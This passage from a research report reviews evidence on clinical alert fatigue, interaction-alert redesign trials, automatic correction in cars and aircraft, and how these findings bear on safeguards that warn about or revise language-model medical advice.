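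Other records are mixed on whether clinicians override a larger share of alerts when they receive more of them. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer had an average override rate of 70%. This pattern fits overload, but prescribers who see many patients with kidney disease may also know more about it. Ancker and colleagues cite a study at another hospital system and an earlier review of many studies that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

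A safeguard for a language model could easily repeat its warnings. If the doctor asks five questions about the woman on warfarin, a checker that treats each answer separately might give the same interaction warning five times. It could avoid this by recording the doctor's first response and repeating the warning only if something relevant about the patient had changed.

### Ignoring alerts for good reason

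Neither account is needed to explain most overrides if most alerts are useless. In Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2022), *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, two Swedish physicians reviewed 405 interaction alerts for patients aged 65 or over and considered further action justified for only 35 (9%). A doctor who read every alert carefully and always decided correctly would have dismissed the other 91%, about the same share that physicians overrode at the Saudi hospital.

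Many of the Swedish alerts described a real interaction that the patient's doctor was already managing. For example, in all 20 alerts that involved warfarin and called for a dose adjustment or separate intake, the clinic was already monitoring the patient's clotting. The software kept displaying such an alert as long as both drugs remained on the list. Earlier alerts may have prompted some of this monitoring, so an alert that looks useless now may once have been useful. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often before reaching consensus (kappa of 0.44), so the 9% is less exact than it looks. They considered action justified for four of the nine alerts in the most serious category.

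An alert's usefulness also depends on who receives it. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, nurse practitioners were about 4.6 times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, after adjustment for differences in their patients and workload. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology, so they more often learned something new from the alerts. Warnings on a language model's answer might likewise be more informative for doctors asking about a field outside their specialty, as OpenEvidence users often do.

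Clinicians can also ignore alerts without feeling fatigued. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said that the alerts were ineffective, so staff did not rely on them and felt no fatigue. Another objected to a prompt about resuscitation plans because it appeared when the clinician opened a patient's chart and had something else to do, though the same prompt might have been welcome an hour later.

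Not every override had a good reason. Reviewers in most studies also found inappropriate overrides, and clinicians in Alabama responded almost the same way to alerts about severe and mild allergies. The most direct evidence that useless alerts worsen clinicians' response to useful ones comes from a chart review of warfarin interactions that Ancker and colleagues cite. In that review, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Low relevance therefore probably explains most overrides, while overload explains some of the dangerous ones. Removing irrelevant alerts would help with both, and trials of redesigned alerts test that remedy better than records can.

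### A prediction model with the same problem

Replacing fixed rules with a statistical model does not by itself make alerts more useful. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records in the United States, sold hospitals a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

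At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of the stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had already recognized many of the sepsis cases it flagged. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one for every 38 flagged stays. By that measure, dismissing an alert would usually have made no difference to the patient's care.

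Epic overhauled the model in 2022, according to the news outlet STAT. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the original model's timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model ranked patients barely better than chance when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. Its higher scores seem to have depended partly on signs in the record that clinicians were already worried about the patient, and an alert based on those signs gives those clinicians little new information.

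## Trials that changed how alerts work

If most overridden alerts are irrelevant, the obvious remedy is to show fewer of them, and several hospitals have done so. Others have made important alerts harder to dismiss. Few studies of these changes were randomized, and most measured how clinicians responded to alerts rather than patient outcomes.

### Ranking alerts by severity

Tiering means sorting alerts by severity and displaying each level differently. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One tiered its alerts, with hard stops for the most severe, and the other displayed every severity level the same way. Over a year, clinicians accepted 29% of 31,876 alerts at the tiered site and 10% of 39,474 at the other.

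Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered site and 34% at the other, but the 100% only shows that the hard stop worked. The rates for moderate alerts, 29% and 10%, are more informative. The presentation slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* suggests that clinicians at the tiered site had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That is plausible, but the two hospitals may have differed in many other ways. Clinicians at the untiered site were more than three times as likely to accept a severe alert as a moderate one, so they could tell them apart to some extent without help from the display.

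Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston made the opposite change in May 2015, losing its tiered alerts when it replaced its own outpatient software with Epic's. The old software blocked the most dangerous drug pairs, asked for a reason before allowing moderately dangerous ones, and displayed a line of red text for the rest. In the hospital's configuration of the new software, every interaction alert interrupted the clinician, who could dismiss a whole batch with one click and without giving a reason. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) found that interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, while acceptance fell from 30.7% to 6.2%.

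The new software had a much larger list of interactions, so many of the extra alerts were probably unimportant. But acceptance also fell for drug pairs on both the old and new lists, so the longer list cannot be the whole explanation.

| Drug pair | Severity | Accepted, old software | Accepted, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | Most severe | 100% (hard stop) | 21.6% |
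| Gemfibrozil and simvastatin | Most severe | 100% (hard stop) | 3.7% |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | Moderate | 31.7% | 17.9% |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | Moderate | 29.6% | 8.9% |

Wright and colleagues think that how alerts fitted into clinicians' work mattered more than how many there were. The old software showed an alert as soon as the clinician selected a drug. The new software waited until she signed her orders, when she had already filled in the details and may have felt committed to the choice. A safeguard on a language model's answer has an advantage in timing, because the doctor usually reads the answer before she writes an order. Putting all the warnings at the end of a long answer, rather than beside the sentences they concern, would reduce that advantage.

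### Turning off low-value alerts

In March 2016 the Boston hospital stopped displaying the least severe interaction alerts unless a clinician ticked a box to see them. This halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of moderate ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. The rise within each severity level suggests that clinicians paid slightly more attention to the alerts that remained, but they still overrode about seven in eight of the most severe. Wright and colleagues suggest that once clinicians stop trusting a system, reducing the number of alerts may not be enough to restore their trust.

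A hospital in Baltimore made a similar change in January 2014, removing all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%).

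The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but clinicians may not have changed their behavior. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and about 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise. Acceptance did not rise for other kinds of alert, staying at 7.7% for duplicate-drug alerts and falling from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

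The best evidence for removing alerts comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. A panel of intensive-care physicians and hospital pharmacists decided which drug interactions mattered for patients already under constant monitoring. They considered only 62% of the potential alerts clinically relevant, according to NEJM Journal Watch. (Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) report in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* that experts in a similar exercise at a single medical center lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent interaction alerts.) All nine Dutch units then switched to the selected alerts, one unit at a time in random order.

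The trial included 9,887 patients and measured how many high-risk combinations they received, which reflects patient safety more directly than a count of clicks. Patients received an average of 26.2 such combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the selected alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024) adds that monitoring for side effects improved and patients spent less time in intensive care.

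The trial did more than remove alerts. According to its protocol, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, only five of the nine units already had interaction alerts. The other four had none until the trial introduced the selected ones. Every unit also got training and two reports comparing its use of risky drug combinations with that of the other units. The 12% is therefore the combined effect of all these changes, and part of it may come from adding good alerts rather than removing bad ones. The units that started without alerts are arguably the more relevant comparison for a safeguard that has not yet issued any warnings, because it could start with a short list of hazards that clinicians have agreed on and never have to regain their trust.

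### A near-hard stop for warfarin and the antibiotic

The old Boston software classified warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as a moderate interaction and let doctors proceed once they gave a reason. Two hospitals in Philadelphia tested a much stronger alert in a trial that began in August 2006. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the new alert or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk of bleeding (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

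The alert appeared when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient who was taking the other. It blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To get around the block, the clinician could call the pharmacy or state in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians gave this reason for only seven alerts.

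| | Near-hard stop | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (in the standard group, recorded but not displayed) | 194 | 148 |
| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

Clinicians re-entered 42.8% of orders with the near-hard stop, compared with 86.5% without it. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. Even an alert that blocks the order may become less effective with repetition.

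The hospitals' ethics review board at first questioned whether denying the alert to the control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the investigators check for harm monthly, and ended it early, after about six months, because of four cases in the intervention group. One patient received the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, did not get preventive treatment with it. Two others received warfarin one day and three days late. The investigators found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but four cases is a lot when only 52 patients had orders that triggered the alert.

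These data do not show whether the alert did more good than harm. The investigators did not count the bleeds it prevented, and they say that doing so would require a further review of patients who received both drugs. The main measure also counts an abandoned order as a success whether or not the clinician was right to abandon it, so all four delays could have looked like successes ten minutes after the alert.

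The trial shows that making strong warnings laborious to override changes what clinicians do far more than removing low-value alerts did in Boston or Baltimore. It does so even when the alert is wrong for the patient. The doctor in the earlier example, who knew that the bacterium was resistant to the other drugs, would have had to phone the pharmacy before her patient could start treatment. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a milder obstacle, used at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, that slows the clinician down without requiring a second person.

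The trial is also relevant to withholding a model's advice, because the alert blocked an order and referred the clinician elsewhere, much as a safeguard blocks an answer and refers the doctor elsewhere. The message said to call the pharmacy, yet two patients waited three days for a drug, so a referral evidently does not guarantee that anyone follows it up. The comparison is imperfect. A doctor whose question gets no answer can still prescribe, so withholding advice should cause fewer delays than blocking an order. But a doctor who sees only a refusal may not know what to ask the pharmacist about, whereas the clinicians in Philadelphia knew which drug they wanted.

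Two of the four delays involved warfarin, although the alert was meant to stop the antibiotic. When two treatments conflict, blocking whichever comes second can withhold the one the patient needs more. A safeguard that withholds a whole answer because two recommendations in it conflict would create the same risk.

### Changing the default

Order forms often come partly filled in. A hospital can preset an opioid prescription to 10 tablets instead of 30, or have the pharmacy dispense the generic version of a drug unless the prescriber ticks a box for the brand. Either setting applies unless the prescriber changes it. Of the older methods, these defaults are the most similar to revising a model's advice, because the preferred option takes effect without a warning or any attention from the clinician.

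Defaults also share revision's weakness, because a prescriber who leaves a default in place has not necessarily agreed with it. The physicians in Alabama, for example, dismissed allergy alerts with whatever reason was preselected. A default can also move decisions in the wrong direction. If the form is preset to 10 tablets, a doctor who would have prescribed 6 may leave it at 10, and a patient recovering from a major operation may go home with only 10 when they need more.

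The worked model helps to explain which defaults are safe, mainly through *n*, the chance that changing a sound decision makes it worse. For generic substitution *n* should be very small, because the two versions contain the same active ingredient and suit nearly all the same patients. It is larger for the number of opioid tablets, which depends on the operation and the patient, and larger still for the choice of antibiotic. Defaults work best where one answer is right for almost everyone, but many hazards in a language model's advice, such as the antibiotic for the woman on warfarin, arise where the right answer depends on the patient.

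The comparison with rewriting has a more basic flaw. People set a default once, and a committee can discuss it beforehand. If 10 tablets turns out to be too few, the same error recurs in every affected prescription, so patients' complaints and repeat prescriptions will reveal it, and one change corrects it. A language model composes each rewrite afresh, so nobody has approved the wording before the doctor sees it, and each rewrite can contain a different error that occurs only once. Good results with defaults would therefore be weak evidence about *n* for a reviser. The prescriber can also see a default on the form and change it, which she cannot do with a silent revision.

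A safeguard could recover part of this advantage by limiting what the reviser may write. Pharmacists could approve a fixed sentence about extra clotting tests for patients who combine warfarin with an interacting antibiotic, and the checker would decide only whether the sentence applies. The checker would still produce false positives, but each would add the same harmless sentence instead of an unpredictable rewrite. If the answer fed into an order form, the software could also preselect the clotting test. That might help with the omissions Wu and colleagues observed, where physicians saw a correct recommendation but left it out of their plans.

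### Deciding which alerts to hide

Someone has to choose which alerts to remove, and expert review is slow. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, 24 physicians and informatics specialists reviewed the hospital's alerts and eliminated 70,000 unnecessary displays a week, a 15% reduction. *Assessing the Value of ChatGPT for Clinical Decision Support Optimization* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes the project and notes that such reviews need repeating and yield less each time, because reviewers find the easy improvements first.

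The researchers therefore asked the original version of ChatGPT how to improve seven of the alerts. Five clinicians rated its 36 suggestions alongside 29 from human experts. ChatGPT wrote 9 of the 20 highest-rated suggestions, but few were ready to use. None of those nine averaged more than 3.2 on a five-point scale for whether the reviewer would accept the suggestion without edits. One included a drug that does not exist. Another proposed excluding patients on chemotherapy from an alert that warns against giving live vaccines to patients with weakened immune systems. Taken literally, this would silence the alert for some of the patients it is meant to protect. Reviewers still rated the idea as useful, presumably because they could see that the rule should include these patients rather than exclude them. Software that applied suggestions automatically would not have corrected the mistake.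 Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but there would still be good reason to have a person review each change to a rule.

Machine learning can also filter alerts without reviewers. A hospital's log records thousands of alerts and how clinicians responded to them, so a model can learn to predict which new alerts clinicians will dismiss, and the software can hide those. But the model learns what clinicians did, which may differ from what they should have done. In the intensive-care study described earlier, clinicians overrode 91.9% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 18% of those overrides inappropriate. A model that predicted these responses perfectly would have no errors by the usual measures of accuracy, but the software would hide 919 of every 1,000 alerts, including about 165 that, by the reviewers' judgment, clinicians should not have overridden.

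Hiding those 165 alerts might do little damage at first, since clinicians would have overridden them anyway. But some overridden alerts still prompt a doctor to monitor the patient more closely, and that benefit would be lost. The mistake would also become permanent, because nobody can respond to a hidden alert, so the log would contain no evidence that a better-designed or better-timed version would have worked.

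In the Boston figures, a model that hid every interaction alert clinicians override more than 95% of the time would hide only one of the four pairs in the table above, gemfibrozil with simvastatin. Experts had ruled out that combination altogether, yet clinicians using the new software overrode the alert 26 times out of 27. The model would keep the moderate warning about citalopram and omeprazole. Twenty-seven alerts is a small number, and a real model would use details about the patient as well as the drug pair. But clinicians accepted so few of these alerts partly because of when and how the software displayed them, and a model trained on the log would still treat the hazards in poorly displayed alerts as unimportant.

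Models that take account of who receives the alert would hide the most alerts from the clinicians who dismiss the most, including those who dismiss them wrongly. It is safer to train models on evidence about the patient or on reviewers' judgments of whether each override was right. The proposal by Masud and colleagues on allergy alerts, for example, relies on the patient's earlier doses. A hospital can also keep showing a small random sample of the alerts it would otherwise hide, and have a pharmacist review them.

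Another form of suppression hides alerts based on how uncertain the model's prediction is, not on clinicians' habits. This avoids copying past mistakes, but it can treat groups of patients unequally, because predictions are often less certain for patients who are rare in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups each have 50 hazards and the checker flags 40 in each. If the software then hides 10% of the alerts for the first group and 40% for the second, and true and false alerts are equally likely to be hidden, 36 true warnings remain for the first group and 24 for the second. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 72% in the first group and to 48% in the second. If the second group is small, the loss will barely change the overall figures, so a hospital would have to measure missed hazards separately for each group. It could also show uncertain alerts passively instead of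 hiding them, which would reduce interruptions without removing the information.

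## Warnings and automatic correction in aviation, cars and patient monitoring

Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings but little with software that changes a decision by itself. Cars and aircraft have had both, sometimes on the same model, and their crash records allow a comparison of the two. Psychologists have also run experiments on how people treat alarms that are often wrong.

### Responding to unreliable alarms

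The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or not at all, after many of them have been false. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, studied it in 138 students who were busy with another task when the alarms went off. Either 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of them or to none. According to the published version, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, the alarms used airliner cockpit sounds and colored lights to signal three levels of urgency. Urgency changed the response rate only modestly.

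Probability matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to every alarm makes the right decision 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for true alarms answered, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for false alarms ignored). A doctor who used probability matching with the checker in the first section's table, whose warnings were right about 30% of the time, would ignore about 28 of its 40 correct warnings.

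Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found a sharper break in how people responded to alarms. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged faulty containers. The share of true alarms was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, depending on the group. By the second half of the experiment, students responded to almost all alarms when at least 70% were true. In the three groups where half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

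The worked model assumed that clinicians' response to warnings falls in a straight line as positive predictive value falls. The average response in this experiment was close to a straight line up to a positive predictive value of 50%, then jumped. But individual students responded very differently, and a hospital's acceptance rate could likewise combine doctors who consider every warning with others who consider none. The payments also counted a missed fault and a needless response as equally bad, so when most alarms were false, students earned the most by ignoring them all. In medicine, missing a hazard usually does more harm than responding needlessly.

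The students in that experiment could not check whether an alarm was true. In a second experiment, 80 other students could check by opening a display, which took about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, most students checked almost all of them, and they made the right decision on 98%. Checking reduced their output on the arithmetic task. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding another task changed how people responded.

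A warning on a language model's answer should therefore come with the information needed to check it, such as the entry in the medication list that shows the warfarin. Doctors would probably check less diligently than the students, who dealt with the alarms in a single session and earned money for each correct decision. The extra-task result also suggests that doctors would check less, since they are usually doing several things at once.

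### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (relaxing when there is none). In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students, who followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. For three of the four groups, a synthesized voice was meant to alert them when the gauge left its safe range. The voice made no errors for one group. For another, it gave 32 false alarms along with 40 true ones, and for a third, it missed 32 of 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. Students knew which kind of error to expect.

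After a true alarm, students with the perfect aid took 0.41 seconds to respond and those with the miss-prone aid took 0.37 seconds. Students with the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still complied with 35% of the false alarms. The misses had no measurable effect on compliance, as the theory predicts.

The false alarms also affected reliance, evidently making students watch the gauge more even when the aid was silent. Before any alarm or failure, students could have left the gauge alone and concentrated on the target. Tracking error in those periods was 243 in the group with false alarms and 182 in the group with misses, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. With about eight students per group, the difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Manzey and colleagues saw no such effect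 in their first experiment, perhaps because their students had no gauge to check. Those students trusted a green light whenever it was right at least 86% of the time, however many false alarms they got.

In the worked model, compliance determines how often a warned clinician catches a hazard, and reliance determines how carefully she reads an answer with no warning. If Dixon and colleagues are right, false warnings could make her read unflagged answers more closely. She would then catch some hazards the checker misses, but have less time for other work. With silent revision, she gets no warnings to comply with and can only rely on the system. Because she never sees its false positives, she cannot learn from experience how much to trust it.

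### Alarms at the bedside

Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 adults over 31 days. Most of the about 2.56 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

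These figures seem to be typical. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86 to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false, and notes that US regulators and accreditors have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, presumably because a missed cardiac arrest is worse for both the patient and the manufacturer than a false alarm. A company that sells a checker for medical advice has the same incentive, although its customers have to deal with the extra warnings.

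According to the same paper, nobody has established how strongly alarm load affects fatigue. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) provides some direct evidence. The researchers filmed nurses at work and found that they responded more slowly when there had been more useless alarms in the previous two hours. This fits the laboratory results, although a nurse who has just seen that a child's sensor is loose also has good reason not to hurry.

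Hospitals can remove many of these alarms. On a cardiac ward in Boston, Whalen, Covelle and colleagues (2014, *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*) changed the default settings to remove audible alarms that needed no response. Audible alarms fell by 89%, with no reported harm to patients, though this was a before-and-after comparison on a single ward. In a randomized trial at a children's hospital, staff met to discuss the patients with the most alarms (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2018, *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*). Such meetings can deal with only a few patients, whereas changing a default affects every patient at once. The patients discussed had fewer alarms afterwards, but the rate for whole wards did not fall.

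### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Forward-collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle in front. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes, in most systems after the driver has not responded to a warning. For some years, carmakers sold the same models with neither system, with the warning alone, or with both, which allowed researchers to compare crash rates among the three versions.

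*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 US states on cars of several makes. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) repeated the analysis for one manufacturer. *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, covered 93 models.

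| Reduction in crashes into the vehicle in front | Warning alone | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|
| Several makes, crashes in 2010–2014 | 27% | 50% |
| General Motors, 2013–2015 models | 17% | 43% |
| Eight carmakers, 2015–2020 models | 16% | 49% |

By these figures, cars that also braked had 31 to 39% fewer such crashes than cars that only warned. But braking may not account for all of that difference. In the General Motors cars, the warning-only system used a camera that could detect a vehicle 60 meters ahead, and it worked only above 25 mph. The braking system had radar with a range of about 110 meters and also worked at very low speeds. Buyers who paid for automatic braking may also have been more careful drivers. The PARTS figures are based on whether a car left the factory with a system, so they include any cars whose owners had switched it off.

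Few newer cars now have the warning alone, so a better comparison on them is unlikely. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) therefore reports only on automatic braking, which cut crashes into the vehicle in front by 49.1% and such crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%. The overall reduction rose from 44% with older versions to 53% with newer ones.

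One system in Cicchino's 2017 analysis, which worked at up to 19 mph, braked without warning the driver first. It reduced these crashes by 43%, so a correction can work well without a warning, at least at low speed. Drivers still notice this correction, though, because the car stops. Automatic braking can also create a hazard, just as a rewrite can introduce an error into a sound answer. Cars with both warning and automatic braking were 20% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped more abruptly than the following driver expected. Injuries in crashes where the equipped car hit another vehicle still fell by more than half.

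Automatic braking does not always reduce crashes more than warnings do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) compared heavy trucks at 62 US carriers. Trucks with a collision warning had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds than trucks with neither system, and trucks with automatic braking had 12% fewer. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings than ordinary motorists because of their training, or the carriers that bought each system may have differed in other ways. If training is the explanation, warnings could also work better for doctors than the figures for ordinary cars suggest.

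The benefit of braking also depends on how well the system detects the hazard. Current systems reduce crashes into other cars by 53%, into motorcycles by 41% and into medium or heavy trucks by 38%, according to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023). PARTS found a reduction of only 8.5% for pedestrians and cyclists, although the system takes the same action. Poor detection is probably not the only reason, because a pedestrian can step out too late for any braking to help.

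Automatic correction has a smaller advantage over warnings in systems that keep a car in its lane. Warning drivers that the car was drifting had no significant effect on crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, while adding automatic steering reduced these crashes by 5.3%. From this evidence alone, few people would conclude that automatic correction is far better.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

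Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Earlier systems in the American F-16 warned the pilot to pull up, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. In 2014 the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which can take over the controls.

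The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and his F-16 went into a steep supersonic dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and he came round and flew home.

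The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count has no comparison group, and some of those pilots might have recovered unaided. But a warning probably would not have helped the unconscious student.

The designers also ranked their three requirements, putting "do no harm" first, "do not get in the pilot's way" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. A pilot in control would normally have turned away by then, so needless interventions are rare. Pilots fly low on purpose and would not have tolerated a system that kept pulling them up.

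### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when an automatic correction is based on a false reading. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

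In October 2018 a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

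Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual it gave to pilots. It had assumed that a crew would recognize an unwanted nose-down movement as a familiar type of fault and cut power to the motor that moves the tail. A different Lion Air crew did that on the same aircraft the day before the crash, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. They did not record this in the log, so the next crew had no warning. The pilots who died also faced a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings, which made the underlying fault harder to identify.

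Boeing told airlines about the cut-off procedure after the first accident, and the Ethiopian crew used it in the second. But by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Being able to cancel a correction helps little if the correction has already done damage that is hard to reverse.

Boeing addressed these faults before the aircraft returned to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and weakly enough that pilots can counter it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also train in a simulator for an MCAS failure.

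### Which of these conditions hold for clinical text

Automatic braking and the F-16 system each deal with one narrow hazard, detect it accurately, respond in a way that people can test in advance, and let the person in charge take back control. A safeguard that rewrites medical advice could meet these conditions for some hazards but not for most.

Some hazards in a language model's answers are narrow and easy to detect, such as a dose with the wrong unit, but in bench tests checkers were much worse at finding misreported values and missing advice. A system that rewrites answers to correct any hazard it suspects would often act on an unreliable signal, like the faulty sensor's.

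The remedy for MCAS suggests one way to reduce that risk. Before changing a dose, a safeguard could require agreement between two sources that are unlikely to fail together, such as the checker's verdict and a rule applied to the prescription record. Two language models are a weaker pair because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the sources disagreed, the safeguard could show a warning and leave the answer unchanged.

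Correction is a harder problem. Braking is the right response to almost any obstacle, and pulling up is the right response to almost any terrain, so engineers can test each maneuver thousands of times. For the woman on warfarin, the right alternative antibiotic depends on her kidney function, her allergies and the bacterium, so no single correction suits every patient with the same hazard. Restoring the correct unit or adding an approved sentence about clotting tests is more like braking, because people can examine the change beforehand.

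When a car brakes automatically, the driver feels it and can usually see whether there was a reason. A doctor reading a silently revised answer gets no similar sign that it was changed, so she can't cancel the change. In this respect she is worse off than the Lion Air pilots, who knew that something was moving the plane's nose. Showing the revision and keeping the original text one click away would let her cancel the change, provided she sees it before she writes the order.

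Differences in timing also make the crash figures a poor guide to how much rewriting would gain over warning. A driver may have only a second or two to respond, and an unconscious pilot can't respond at all, so much of the benefit of automatic action comes from cases where a warning arrives too late. A doctor usually has time to act on a warning, even if she lacks the attention. Most braking systems and the F-16 system also act only after the person has had a chance to respond, whereas a safeguard that revises an answer acts before the doctor reads it.

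## Experiments with clinicians given flawed model advice

Doctors usually have time to check a model's answer, but they may still miss errors in it. Researchers can plant errors in the advice to measure how often doctors miss them, then test whether adding a warning helps.

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

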